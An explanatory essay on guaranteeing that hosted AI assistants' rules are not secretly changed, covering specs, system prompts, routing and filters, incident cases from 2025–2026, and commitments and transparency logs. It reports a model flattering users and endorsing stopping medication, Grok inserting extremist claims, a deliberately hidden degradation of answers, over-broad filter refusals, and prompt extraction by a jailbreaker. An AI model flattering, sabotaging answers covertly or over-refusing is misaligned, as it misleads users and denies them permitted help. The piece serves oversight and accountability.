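# Can an AI system's rules be guaranteed against secret changes by its developer?

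## What an AI system's rules consist of

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their developers control, so users never hold a copy of the program that answers their requests. With software installed on their own computer, users can compare the current file with an earlier copy to check for changes. The developer of a hosted assistant can change the program between one request and the next without anything looking different on the user's screen.

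A *secret update* is any change to an AI system that alters its behaviour and that the developer does not disclose to the people who rely on it. After such an update, they are unknowingly consulting a different system from the one that somebody described or audited. This hardly matters for a casual question, but it matters a good deal to a hospital that tested an assistant on drug interactions in March and still relies on it in June, or to a ministry that commissioned an audit for political slant.

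An AI system's "rules" can mean the text its developer publishes, the instructions that operate while the system runs, or the tendencies the model learned in training. The developer can change any of these without changing the others, which makes it difficult to guarantee that the published rules stay in force until the developer announces a change.

### Three senses of "rules"

A *model spec* is a published document that describes how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan counted no other developers with a published spec. A separate usage policy sets out what customers may use the product for.

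An AI system's published rules are separate from the software that runs it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation" and adds that it describes the model and not the whole product. OpenAI also usually writes the spec to be zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. Some mismatch between the two is therefore intended, and an outsider who finds one cannot immediately tell whether it is a bug, a lag or a breach.

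The operative instructions apply while the system runs. The best known is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer (or a business building on the model) adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Chan distinguishes it from the spec because a system prompt usually contains operational details, such as which tools the model may use, and because a spec is written for human readers and may never reach the model during a conversation. This category also includes filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and routing software, which decides which model receives a request.

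Rules of this kind change quickly. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared the published system prompts of Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. He found that Anthropic had added a long ban on reproducing lyrics, poems and book passages, and had removed text that let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning.

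An AI system's rules also include the dispositions in its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. These dispositions are tendencies, not sentences of the spec that someone could look up in the weights, and engineers learn what they are largely by testing the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own spec had an entire section against sycophancy. The model's behaviour had departed from that text, which had not changed. OpenAI gives four reasons why its production models do not yet fully match the spec: training can lag behind the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the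 right answers in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere.

A developer can also change its spec without changing the model's behaviour. Chan warns that a developer might do this in response to public criticism.

### The parts of the deployed system

The *deployed system* is everything that shapes an answer: weights, system prompt, filters, routing, sampling settings, tools and memory. Some parts change more often than others, and different people can change each one.

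| Part | Who can change it | How quickly | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training or by swapping in another version | About a day for a swap; longer for new training | Perhaps, as a shift in tone or ability |
| System prompt | The developer, a business building on the model, an employee with access | Hours or less | Only if someone publishes or extracts the text |
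| Filters | The developer | Hours for a setting; longer for a new filter | Yes if a refusal carries a notice; otherwise hardly |
| Routing | The developer or a cloud company hosting the model | Almost at once | Rarely |
| Sampling settings (how the system picks each next word from the model's probabilities) | The developer and, for some models, the customer | Almost at once | Hardly ever from a single answer |
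| Tools, such as web search | The developer and the customer | Hours to days | Yes if a tool disappears; less so if its limits change |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The user, by using the product, and the developer, by redesigning it | Continuously | In part |

The first two speeds come from the sycophancy episode, and the rest are estimates based on how such software generally works. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI also observed that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, so the system differed slightly between people using the same model on the same day.

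OpenAI had not published the prompt it changed on Sunday night. Outsiders learned what the change was because a well-known jailbreaker had tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the fix, and Willison compared the two texts, as he recounts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. That is a poor basis for oversight, and unpublished prompts were not unusual. Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI published system prompts for their leading models.

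Publication is often partial as well. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The published prompt no longer mentioned ending abusive conversations, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to additional blocks of instructions for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's description of unpublished versions makes this one plausible.

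Filters are even harder to observe, because they can work without refusing a request. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user, a design Anthropic later replaced with a fallback to another model.

### What a model name covers

People who want to know whether a system has changed usually look at its name, but the name identifies only the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each full model ID, such as `claude-opus-4-6`, refers to a single fixed snapshot, and any new weights get a new ID. Anthropic says the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers (its filters) and the sampling logic, can change while the ID stays the same. It advises customers who see odd differences in a stable model to suspect an infrastructure update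 first.

In a recent example of this, Anthropic told customers in its *Claude Platform release notes* of 3 November 2026 that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks it as machine-made. The watermark may be missing from Sonnet 4.6's text when a customer changes the sampling settings, which suggests that Anthropic applies it at the sampling step, outside the weights. Anthropic therefore changed how the system produces text while keeping the same model ID and presumably the same weights.

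Other model names are *aliases*, labels that the developer can point at a new model at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates between 24 June and 24 November 2026 to `chat-latest`, the alias for the model currently in ChatGPT. OpenAI tells customers that this alias will change and recommends other models for production use. An alias can also refer to different models on different platforms. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, `opus` refers to Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry.

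Product names are the least precise identifiers. OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. Each involved new training, and all five were released under the name "GPT-4o". A user who wrote down only the model's name would have little record of which version she had used.

### Four kinds of change

An announced change is one the developer tells people about, ideally before it takes effect, though the notice can come afterwards. On 20 October 2026, for example, Anthropic told customers that agent sessions on its platform were following their organisation's web search settings. One setting had applied since 6 October and another since 14 October.

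A company can also authorise a change and tell nobody, or disclose too little to be useful. OpenAI's April 2025 update came close to this. The company admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail.

Sometimes an insider changes an AI system's rules without authority. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, xAI said this happened in May 2025, when an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its chatbot Grok steered its answers on a political topic.

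Some changes are accidental. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images, which had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Any results they had gathered on visual tasks before the fix described an earlier version of the system, even though the model names stayed the same.

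The categories overlap in practice. The April 2025 update, for example, was an authorised change with an accidental effect. The categories also all look alike to users, who see different answers and have only the developer's explanation of why. An outsider cannot tell whether a change came from a rogue employee or from a company policy that the company would rather disown. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because access controls can stop a rogue employee but not a decision by management.

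### What a guarantee could promise

Predictability and auditability are easy to confuse. A system is *predictable* if users can form correct expectations about its behaviour and learn of changes in time to adjust. It is *auditable* if someone other than the developer can establish afterwards what the system was and what it did. A system can have either property without the other. A stable system from an honest but secretive company is predictable, though nobody can audit it. If a company rewrites its system's prompt every morning and faithfully logs each version, the system is auditable but not very predictable.

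*Tamper-evident* means that people can detect a change, though they may be unable to prevent it. *Tamper-proof* means that nobody can make the change at all, which is probably the wrong goal for a deployed AI system because developers need to patch faults, sometimes within hours. If OpenAI had been unable to alter GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025, users would have had the sycophantic version for longer. A sensible guarantee lets developers make such changes but makes it impossible to hide them.

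A *threat model* states what the adversary can do, and here the adversary includes the developer. That is a harsh assumption, and none of the episodes above shows a company lying about which system it ran. But a check that depends on the developer's honesty, while it can catch a rogue employee or a software bug, leaves users with only the company's word about its own conduct.

A dishonest developer runs the servers, so it can give an auditor one system and the public another. It keeps the logs, so it can delete or backdate entries. It also writes the documentation and assigns the names, so it can publish one system prompt while using another. Chan adds that a developer could misrepresent how well its models follow the spec, or omit objectionable behaviour from the spec. His example is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. A model with such a loyalty could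 be dangerous even if it obeyed every published rule.

The threat model also assumes that even a dishonest developer cannot break standard cryptography and does not control every outside observer. Much of the disagreement about these tools is over whether the developer could pressure the chip manufacturer, the cloud company or the auditor, which varies by tool.

### Five links

A guarantee against secret changes depends on several conditions, and it fails if any one of them fails. For example, in its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. (A system message is how a system prompt reaches the model.) A user could rely on that promise without trusting OpenAI only if five conditions held.

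1. The developer has stated the rule. OpenAI has, in public and in fairly plain words, though people will disagree about what counts as compromising objectivity.

2. A commitment fixes the system. A *commitment* is a published value that binds its author to hidden data, which the author can later reveal or prove things about. The usual ingredient is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. OpenAI could publish a hash of ChatGPT's system prompt without showing the prompt to anyone, and could not afterwards pass off a different text as the original. The hash would cover the prompt alone. Filters, routing and weights would each need their own, or the developer could simply move the slant to a part that it had not committed to.

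3. The developer records every change. Each new prompt would need a new entry, in a record that OpenAI could not quietly rewrite and that looked the same to everyone who consulted it.

4. The recorded system is the one that answers. A perfect record of prompts proves nothing about a given conversation if the servers used some other prompt, and the user sees only the answer. Chan suggests that developers could let hardware sign a statement about which prompt is in use, at some possible cost in performance.

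5. That system follows the rule. Suppose the prompt is scrupulously neutral, and everyone can verify that ChatGPT used it. The model may still slant its answers because of something it learned in training, and then OpenAI has kept its promise about system messages to the letter while the user gets a biased answer anyway.

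## Undisclosed changes in 2025 and 2026

Between February 2025 and June 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each changed how an assistant behaved without properly telling its users. Some of these changes were deliberate and others were bugs. Usually users noticed something odd, and the company explained it days or weeks later. Those explanations are the main evidence for what happened, and outsiders have had few ways to check them.

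### Hidden safeguards: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with them, the two have the same weights. They differ in their safety filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, for example one about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

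Mythos 5 and Fable 5 therefore used the same weights under different rules, and their results differed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a safety filter was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the work. On hacking tests, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers that removed the biology filters but kept the hacking filters, and a hash of the weights would be the same for all three versions.

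Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these filters switched them to Opus 4.8. It made an exception for requests that it judged to be about building frontier language models. In the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, only less well. Anthropic listed some possible methods:

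- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that sit beside the originals.

Anthropic did not say which of these it used. If it used the last one, flagged requests ran on slightly different weights under the same model name.

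News reports disagreed about the facts. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction, and that Fable 5 quietly passed requests to a lesser model. The original card contradicts both claims. The first mistake is understandable, because the disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document and Anthropic left it out of the launch announcement, which described the other new filters one by one. The announcement also stated that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in any session without a switch to Opus 4.8, which could not have been true of the sessions in which Anthropic was deliberately weakening Fable 5.

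The practice was public, but nobody could detect it in a conversation. Even a researcher who had read page 13 could not tell whether a poor answer came from a deliberate limit or an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That could still be a large share of one laboratory's work. If the affected organisations sent an average volume of requests, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi also quotes Anthropic as saying it expected minimal effects on anything except frontier model development. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

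#### Why Anthropic hid them

Anthropic said it limited this help because it feared speeding up rival developers whose systems might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It gave a separate reason for hiding the limit.

Anthropic explained the secrecy after the backlash, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Users who see each refusal from a visible filter can reword a request until it gets through, and so learn where the filter's boundary lies. Anthropic said that making a visible filter robust against this takes time. A hidden filter doesn't give users this feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, catch fewer innocent requests and release the model sooner.

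This is an advantage, but it probably works best against people it isn't aimed at. A well-funded rival that had read the card could run the same tasks on several models and look for a gap in performance, while a student with a bug in her training code would be more likely to blame herself than to suspect the model.

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and hacking, and suspected that the company was protecting its market position. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably, because a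 low score might reflect the hidden limit.

Other critics objected to the limit itself, whether or not it was hidden. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers whose software sent requests to the model through Anthropic's API would receive a reason for each refusal. This addressed the objection to secrecy, but the limit remained, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card. The card's changelog records the replacement,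 but readers can find the original wording only in other people's quotations.

The visible version had a drawback, as Anthropic's own argument implied. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the filters. But users can report false alarms they can see. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the system downgrade him to Opus 4.8. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer.

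### System prompts: Grok

xAI had three incidents with Grok in 2025. In February, users who got Grok to show its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said publicly that an employee had added the line without asking for approval. xAI removed it.

On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. People noticed within hours because these replies are public. xAI blamed the unauthorised modification described earlier and said whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

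The July incident was the worst of the three, and accounts of its cause differ. On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic comments, some of which praised Hitler. Chan attributes them to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In its apology on 12 July, xAI instead blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. For 16 hours, it said, outdated instructions made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI did not call this update unauthorised. If its account is right, Chan's description fits the May incident better.

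By then, outsiders could check the published prompts. The GitHub repository showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted this line on 8 July. This useful evidence came from the company's own records within a day. But the repository held only the text of the prompts, not the code around them, so nobody outside xAI could test the explanation about upstream code. Chan also observes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures against unauthorised prompt changes, three months after xAI had promised some.

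### Weights: GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the clearest case in which the weights changed. In its later review, the company acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it released the update because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

Users noticed the problem within days and posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One Reddit user said it had supported a decision to stop taking medication, according to Infobae (2026). OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as the thumbs-up button, and that this had pushed the model towards insincere support. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a faulty update could reach many of them before anyone diagnosed the fault.

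With a public fingerprint of the weights, all of these people could have known that OpenAI had changed the model, but they would still have had to use the new version to find out that it flattered people.

### Routing: ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users noticed that the product sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had chosen, seemingly most often in emotional conversations. cdr.cz's *OpenAI čelí kritice*, a Czech report on the complaints, describes users who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-5 and were suddenly switched to a more restrictive model. One of them called the model menu "theatre". Users could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it occurred.

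Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive, replied on social media that the switching was temporary and applied to single messages on sensitive and emotional topics. OpenAI wanted a more cautious model to answer people who might be in distress, which was a reasonable aim, especially a few months after a version of GPT-4o had endorsed dangerous decisions. OpenAI had said earlier that it was working on better responses to users in distress, but subscribers could not tell from that general statement which model had written a particular answer.

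This change did not alter any model's weights. Hardware attestation could expose such a switch only if it covered the routing software and users received the attestation with each answer.

### Infrastructure: Claude in August and September 2025

The software that runs a model can also change the model's answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced complaints from that summer to three faults that overlapped in time.

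On 5 August Anthropic's routing software began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers then increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none.

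On 25 August, a misconfiguration began giving high probabilities to very unlikely *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

In the same week, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each token. They removed a workaround dating from December 2024 because they thought they had fixed the problem it addressed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips. Without the workaround, the system sometimes discarded the most probable token. The fault came and went depending on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

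Users had started complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It published its full account on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also made the problem harder to find, because they kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported.

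The first notices understated the problem. In one from 9 September, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had been resolved. Three days later, in *Model output quality* (2025), a log of status updates, the company added Opus 3 to the affected models. It did not finish installing the routing fix on Amazon's cloud service until 18 September.

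Many users had suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude to save money. Anthropic denied this and said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail in its account, which includes pieces of the faulty code, makes the denial fairly credible, but outsiders had no way to confirm it. Regular tests by outsiders might have detected the decline earlier, but they could not have shown whether the cause was a bug or a cost-saving measure.

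### Product software: Claude Code in 2026

Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company again found three causes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It wanted to cut long delays. It reversed the change on 7 April.
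- On 26 March it tried to save work by deleting the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped final answers at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail, and the text between actions at 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a drop of 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

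Anthropic explained the lower default effort level in a message inside the product, though most users then stayed on medium effort and some concluded that Claude had become less intelligent. Goldman writes that the company "quietly" rolled out changes that degraded the tool, but "quietly" describes the other two changes better than this one.

None of the three changes altered the models' weights, and Anthropic said that customers who used its models directly through the API were unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded but the models themselves were not the cause.

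At least one user, Stella Laurenzo, documented the decline in detail. She analysed 6,852 of Claude Code's session files, which record what the tool did step by step, and published her findings on GitHub. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. She could do this analysis only because Claude Code leaves detailed records, and someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice has nothing comparable to analyse.

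Anthropic's staff missed the faults partly because many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An unrelated experiment also suppressed the deletion bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The company promised to have more staff use the public build, test every change to the system prompt more widely and release risky changes gradually. It said specific, reproducible examples from users had made the fixes possible.

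In the same post, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards that intentionally degraded the model for some requests. The statement may have been true when Anthropic wrote it, and it was about complaints of declining quality rather than misuse. But a user who relied on it as a promise would have been wrong by June.

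### A documented change: GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI handled a later update differently. On 29 October 2026, it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. It published an addendum to the model's system card the same day, and the results were mixed. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

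The addendum also covers health questions, which OpenAI tests with a set of benchmarks called HealthBench and a separate one for mental health.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
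| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so shorter answers alone should not explain its fall. OpenAI gives a standard error (a measure of random variation) of about 0.97 points for the new version's mental health score. If the old version's standard error was similar, that score's drop of about three points is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real.

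A clinic that used the free version could have read these figures and stopped relying on it, a chance that users of GPT-4o did not have in April 2025. But the disclosure has gaps. OpenAI shows the factual error rates only in a chart, without exact numbers. Infobae also cites Mixed, a website that covers AI, which pointed out that OpenAI offered no sample conversations or comparative results to show that the flattery had decreased. Both versions share a name, and readers have to trust that OpenAI serves the version it tested.

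### Which parts changed

The companies made twelve changes in these cases, excluding GPT-6 Luna and counting each fault in Anthropic's two accounts separately. Only the GPT-4o update clearly replaced a model's weights, though Fable 5's hidden limit may have added extra weights. The rest were changes to prompts, routing, settings or the surrounding software, which would not have altered a published hash of the weights. A public log of system prompts would have covered some of them, such as the February and May changes to Grok and the word limits in Claude Code.

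In most of these cases, users noticed the change because it made the answers strange or worse. By most accounts, people instead learned of Fable 5's hidden limit from the system card, within hours of the release and before many of them could have run into it. If Anthropic had left the limit out of the card, it might have gone unnoticed for a long time, since it affected only 0.03% of traffic. Developers may have made other changes like it without disclosing them, and a list of known incidents cannot show how many.

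## Commitments and public logs of updates

Fable 5's hidden limit became public because Anthropic chose to mention it. Cryptographic tools could give developers less choice about whether such changes come to light. A commitment fixes a record of what a system consisted of on a given day, and a public log keeps those commitments in order, so the developer can't later deny a change or misstate its date. Both tools are cheap to run, and computer scientists have understood them for decades. They can establish what the system is and record its changes, which are two of the five conditions for a guarantee.

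### Hashes and salts

The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and a tiny edit changes the fingerprint completely. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A plain hash is a poor way to keep a secret that people can guess. If a filter has four possible settings, anyone can hash all four and see which result matches the published value. Cryptographers prevent this by adding a *salt*, a long random number, before hashing:

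C = H(m, r)

Here m is the hidden data, r is the salt and C is the commitment that the developer publishes. To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute C. The scheme has two properties:

- It is *binding*: the developer cannot find a different m and r that give the same C.
- It is *hiding*: C gives away nothing useful about m, because nobody can test a guess without knowing r.

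*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, which outsiders cannot read and its author cannot replace. People can copy and share a commitment freely, so unlike an envelope, it does not need to be guarded.

A developer can still refuse to reveal the file it committed to. It can also lose the salt, or publish a random string that never corresponded to any file. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that observers would then know that the developer had misbehaved, but not how. An oversight body could punish this by assuming the worst about the missing file. American federal courts may already make a similar assumption when a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side.

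The developer can also commit to several prompts and decide later which one to reveal. For example, it could commit to a neutral prompt and a slanted one on Monday, use the slanted one, and reveal the neutral one when somebody complains. Each commitment is binding on its own, so this trick fails only if the developer had to declare on Monday which commitment described the system in use.

### A manifest of the whole system

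A *manifest* lists a system's parts with a fingerprint of each. Suppose an assistant has six parts. The developer makes a separate commitment to each one, then hashes the six commitments together to get a single value, the root. On Tuesday, an engineer edits one line of the system prompt. The table uses made-up values of four characters each.

| Part | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
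| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | 03b9 | 03b9 |
| System prompt | b20f | 91d4 |
| Filters | e6a7 | e6a7 |
| Routing rules | 4d52 | 4d52 |
| Sampling settings | 18fc | 18fc |
| **Root** | **5ae3** | **c07b** |

The edit changes the prompt's commitment, which changes the root. If the developer publishes only the root, outsiders learn that something changed. If it publishes all six commitments, they also learn that the prompt changed. The developer can reveal the prompt and keep the other parts secret by publishing the prompt, its salt and the other five commitments, from which anyone can recompute the root.

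The developer should reuse a part's salt until that part changes, because a new salt would make an unchanged filter look changed. Once the part changes, it needs a new salt. Otherwise, anyone who learned the old salt when the developer opened Monday's prompt could use it to test guesses about Tuesday's.

If the developer had hashed only the weights, Monday's and Tuesday's hashes would be identical. A useful manifest also needs two rows beyond the six above, one for the tools and one for the software that runs the model, which caused some of Claude's faults in 2025. Memory is harder to include because it differs from person to person. The developer can commit to the code that manages memory, but one public root can't cover what the assistant has stored about each user. A model that kept learning after release would need a chain of hashes, one for every state it passed through.

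An honest developer may also have several manifests in use at once. Anthropic uses different core prompts in different chats, and it has promised to release risky changes gradually, so some customers get the new version while others still have the old one. Each variant would need its own manifest and a public statement of who receives it, because otherwise a gradual release would look the same as singling somebody out.

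### One policy for everyone

Kroll and colleagues wrote about decisions such as visas, tax audits and credit, where people often suspect special treatment. An audited taxpayer may wonder whether she was selected under a rule or singled out by an official. Publishing the rule would help tax cheats, and it would not prove that the agency had applied it in her case. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose a narrower goal, *procedural regularity*, meaning that the authority fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones in every case.

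An authority could demonstrate this as follows:

1. It commits to its decision policy before it sees any cases, and publishes the commitment somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
2. In each case, it commits to the input (say, a tax return) and to the outcome.
3. It publishes a mathematical proof that the committed policy turns that input into that outcome. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing any of the three.
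4. If somebody challenges the outcome in court, it opens the commitments for the judge.

A commitment older than the tax returns prevents a corrupt tax authority from picking its victims, guessing what their returns will contain and then writing a policy that catches them. Anyone can also check that the same policy commitment appears in every case.

Random choices create another opportunity for cheating. The US State Department, for example, holds a yearly lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas. A dishonest official could run a correct lottery program many times and keep the draw he liked best. Kroll and colleagues suggest generating all the random choices from one starting number, the *seed*, which the agency should not control alone. The agency could make the seed by combining a number it had committed to long before with numbers from the applicants and from a trusted outside source.

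An AI developer could make a similar promise without publishing its prompts. It could commit to one manifest and declare that every user of a product received that system on a given date. If the declaration was true, a ministry and a newspaper would know that they had consulted the same assistant, but not whether it was any good. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good, and a developer that gave everyone the same slanted prompt would still meet that standard.

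Kroll and colleagues also describe an older example of secret updates, in voting software. Many American jurisdictions require this software to be certified before election officials may use it. In many cases, officials have run newer, uncertified versions anyway, under pressure to fix bugs or add functions. One such update led to a lawsuit in Ohio over the 2012 presidential election. AI developers face the same pressure far more often.

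### How a transparency log works

A newspaper notice is enough for a policy that changes once a year, but an assistant may change every week, so its users need a record that they can search and that the developer cannot secretly rewrite. xAI's GitHub repository of Grok prompts partly meets this need. Git, the software underlying GitHub, links each version to the previous one by its hash, but the repository's owner can replace the entire history, and only people who had kept a copy would notice.

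A *transparency log* gives everyone a cheap way to notice. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify one for website certificates and observe that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. It relies on a *Merkle tree*, a structure in which the operator hashes the entries and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. Here is a log of four manifests, e0 to e3:

```
              root
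            /      \
          p          q
        /   \      /   \
       a     b    c     d
       |     |    |     |
       e0    e1   e2    e3
```

The letters a to d are the hashes of the four entries. p is the hash of a and b together, q is the hash of c and d, and the root is the hash of p and q. In practice, the operator puts one marker byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

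The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head. Anyone who saves this record can later check the operator's log against it.

An inclusion proof lets a user check whether e2 is in the log. The operator sends her d and p. She hashes e2 to get c, hashes c with d to get q, and hashes p with q. If the result equals the signed root, the log contains e2 exactly as she has it, because changing even one character would change the result.

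A month later the log has seven entries and a new root, and the user wants to check that the first four entries are unchanged. The operator sends her a **consistency proof**, which here is a single value, the combined hash of the three new entries. She hashes her old root with this value and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted e1, the two would not match, and the operator could not invent a value that made them match without breaking the hash function. One value is enough because the first four entries fill half of the new tree. Other sizes need a few more hashes, and going from three entries to seven takes four.

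An inclusion proof stays small because it needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size. A tree of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Downloading the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. A developer that logged an update every minute would need two years to reach that size, and a phone could still check any entry instantly.

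### The precedent: website certificates

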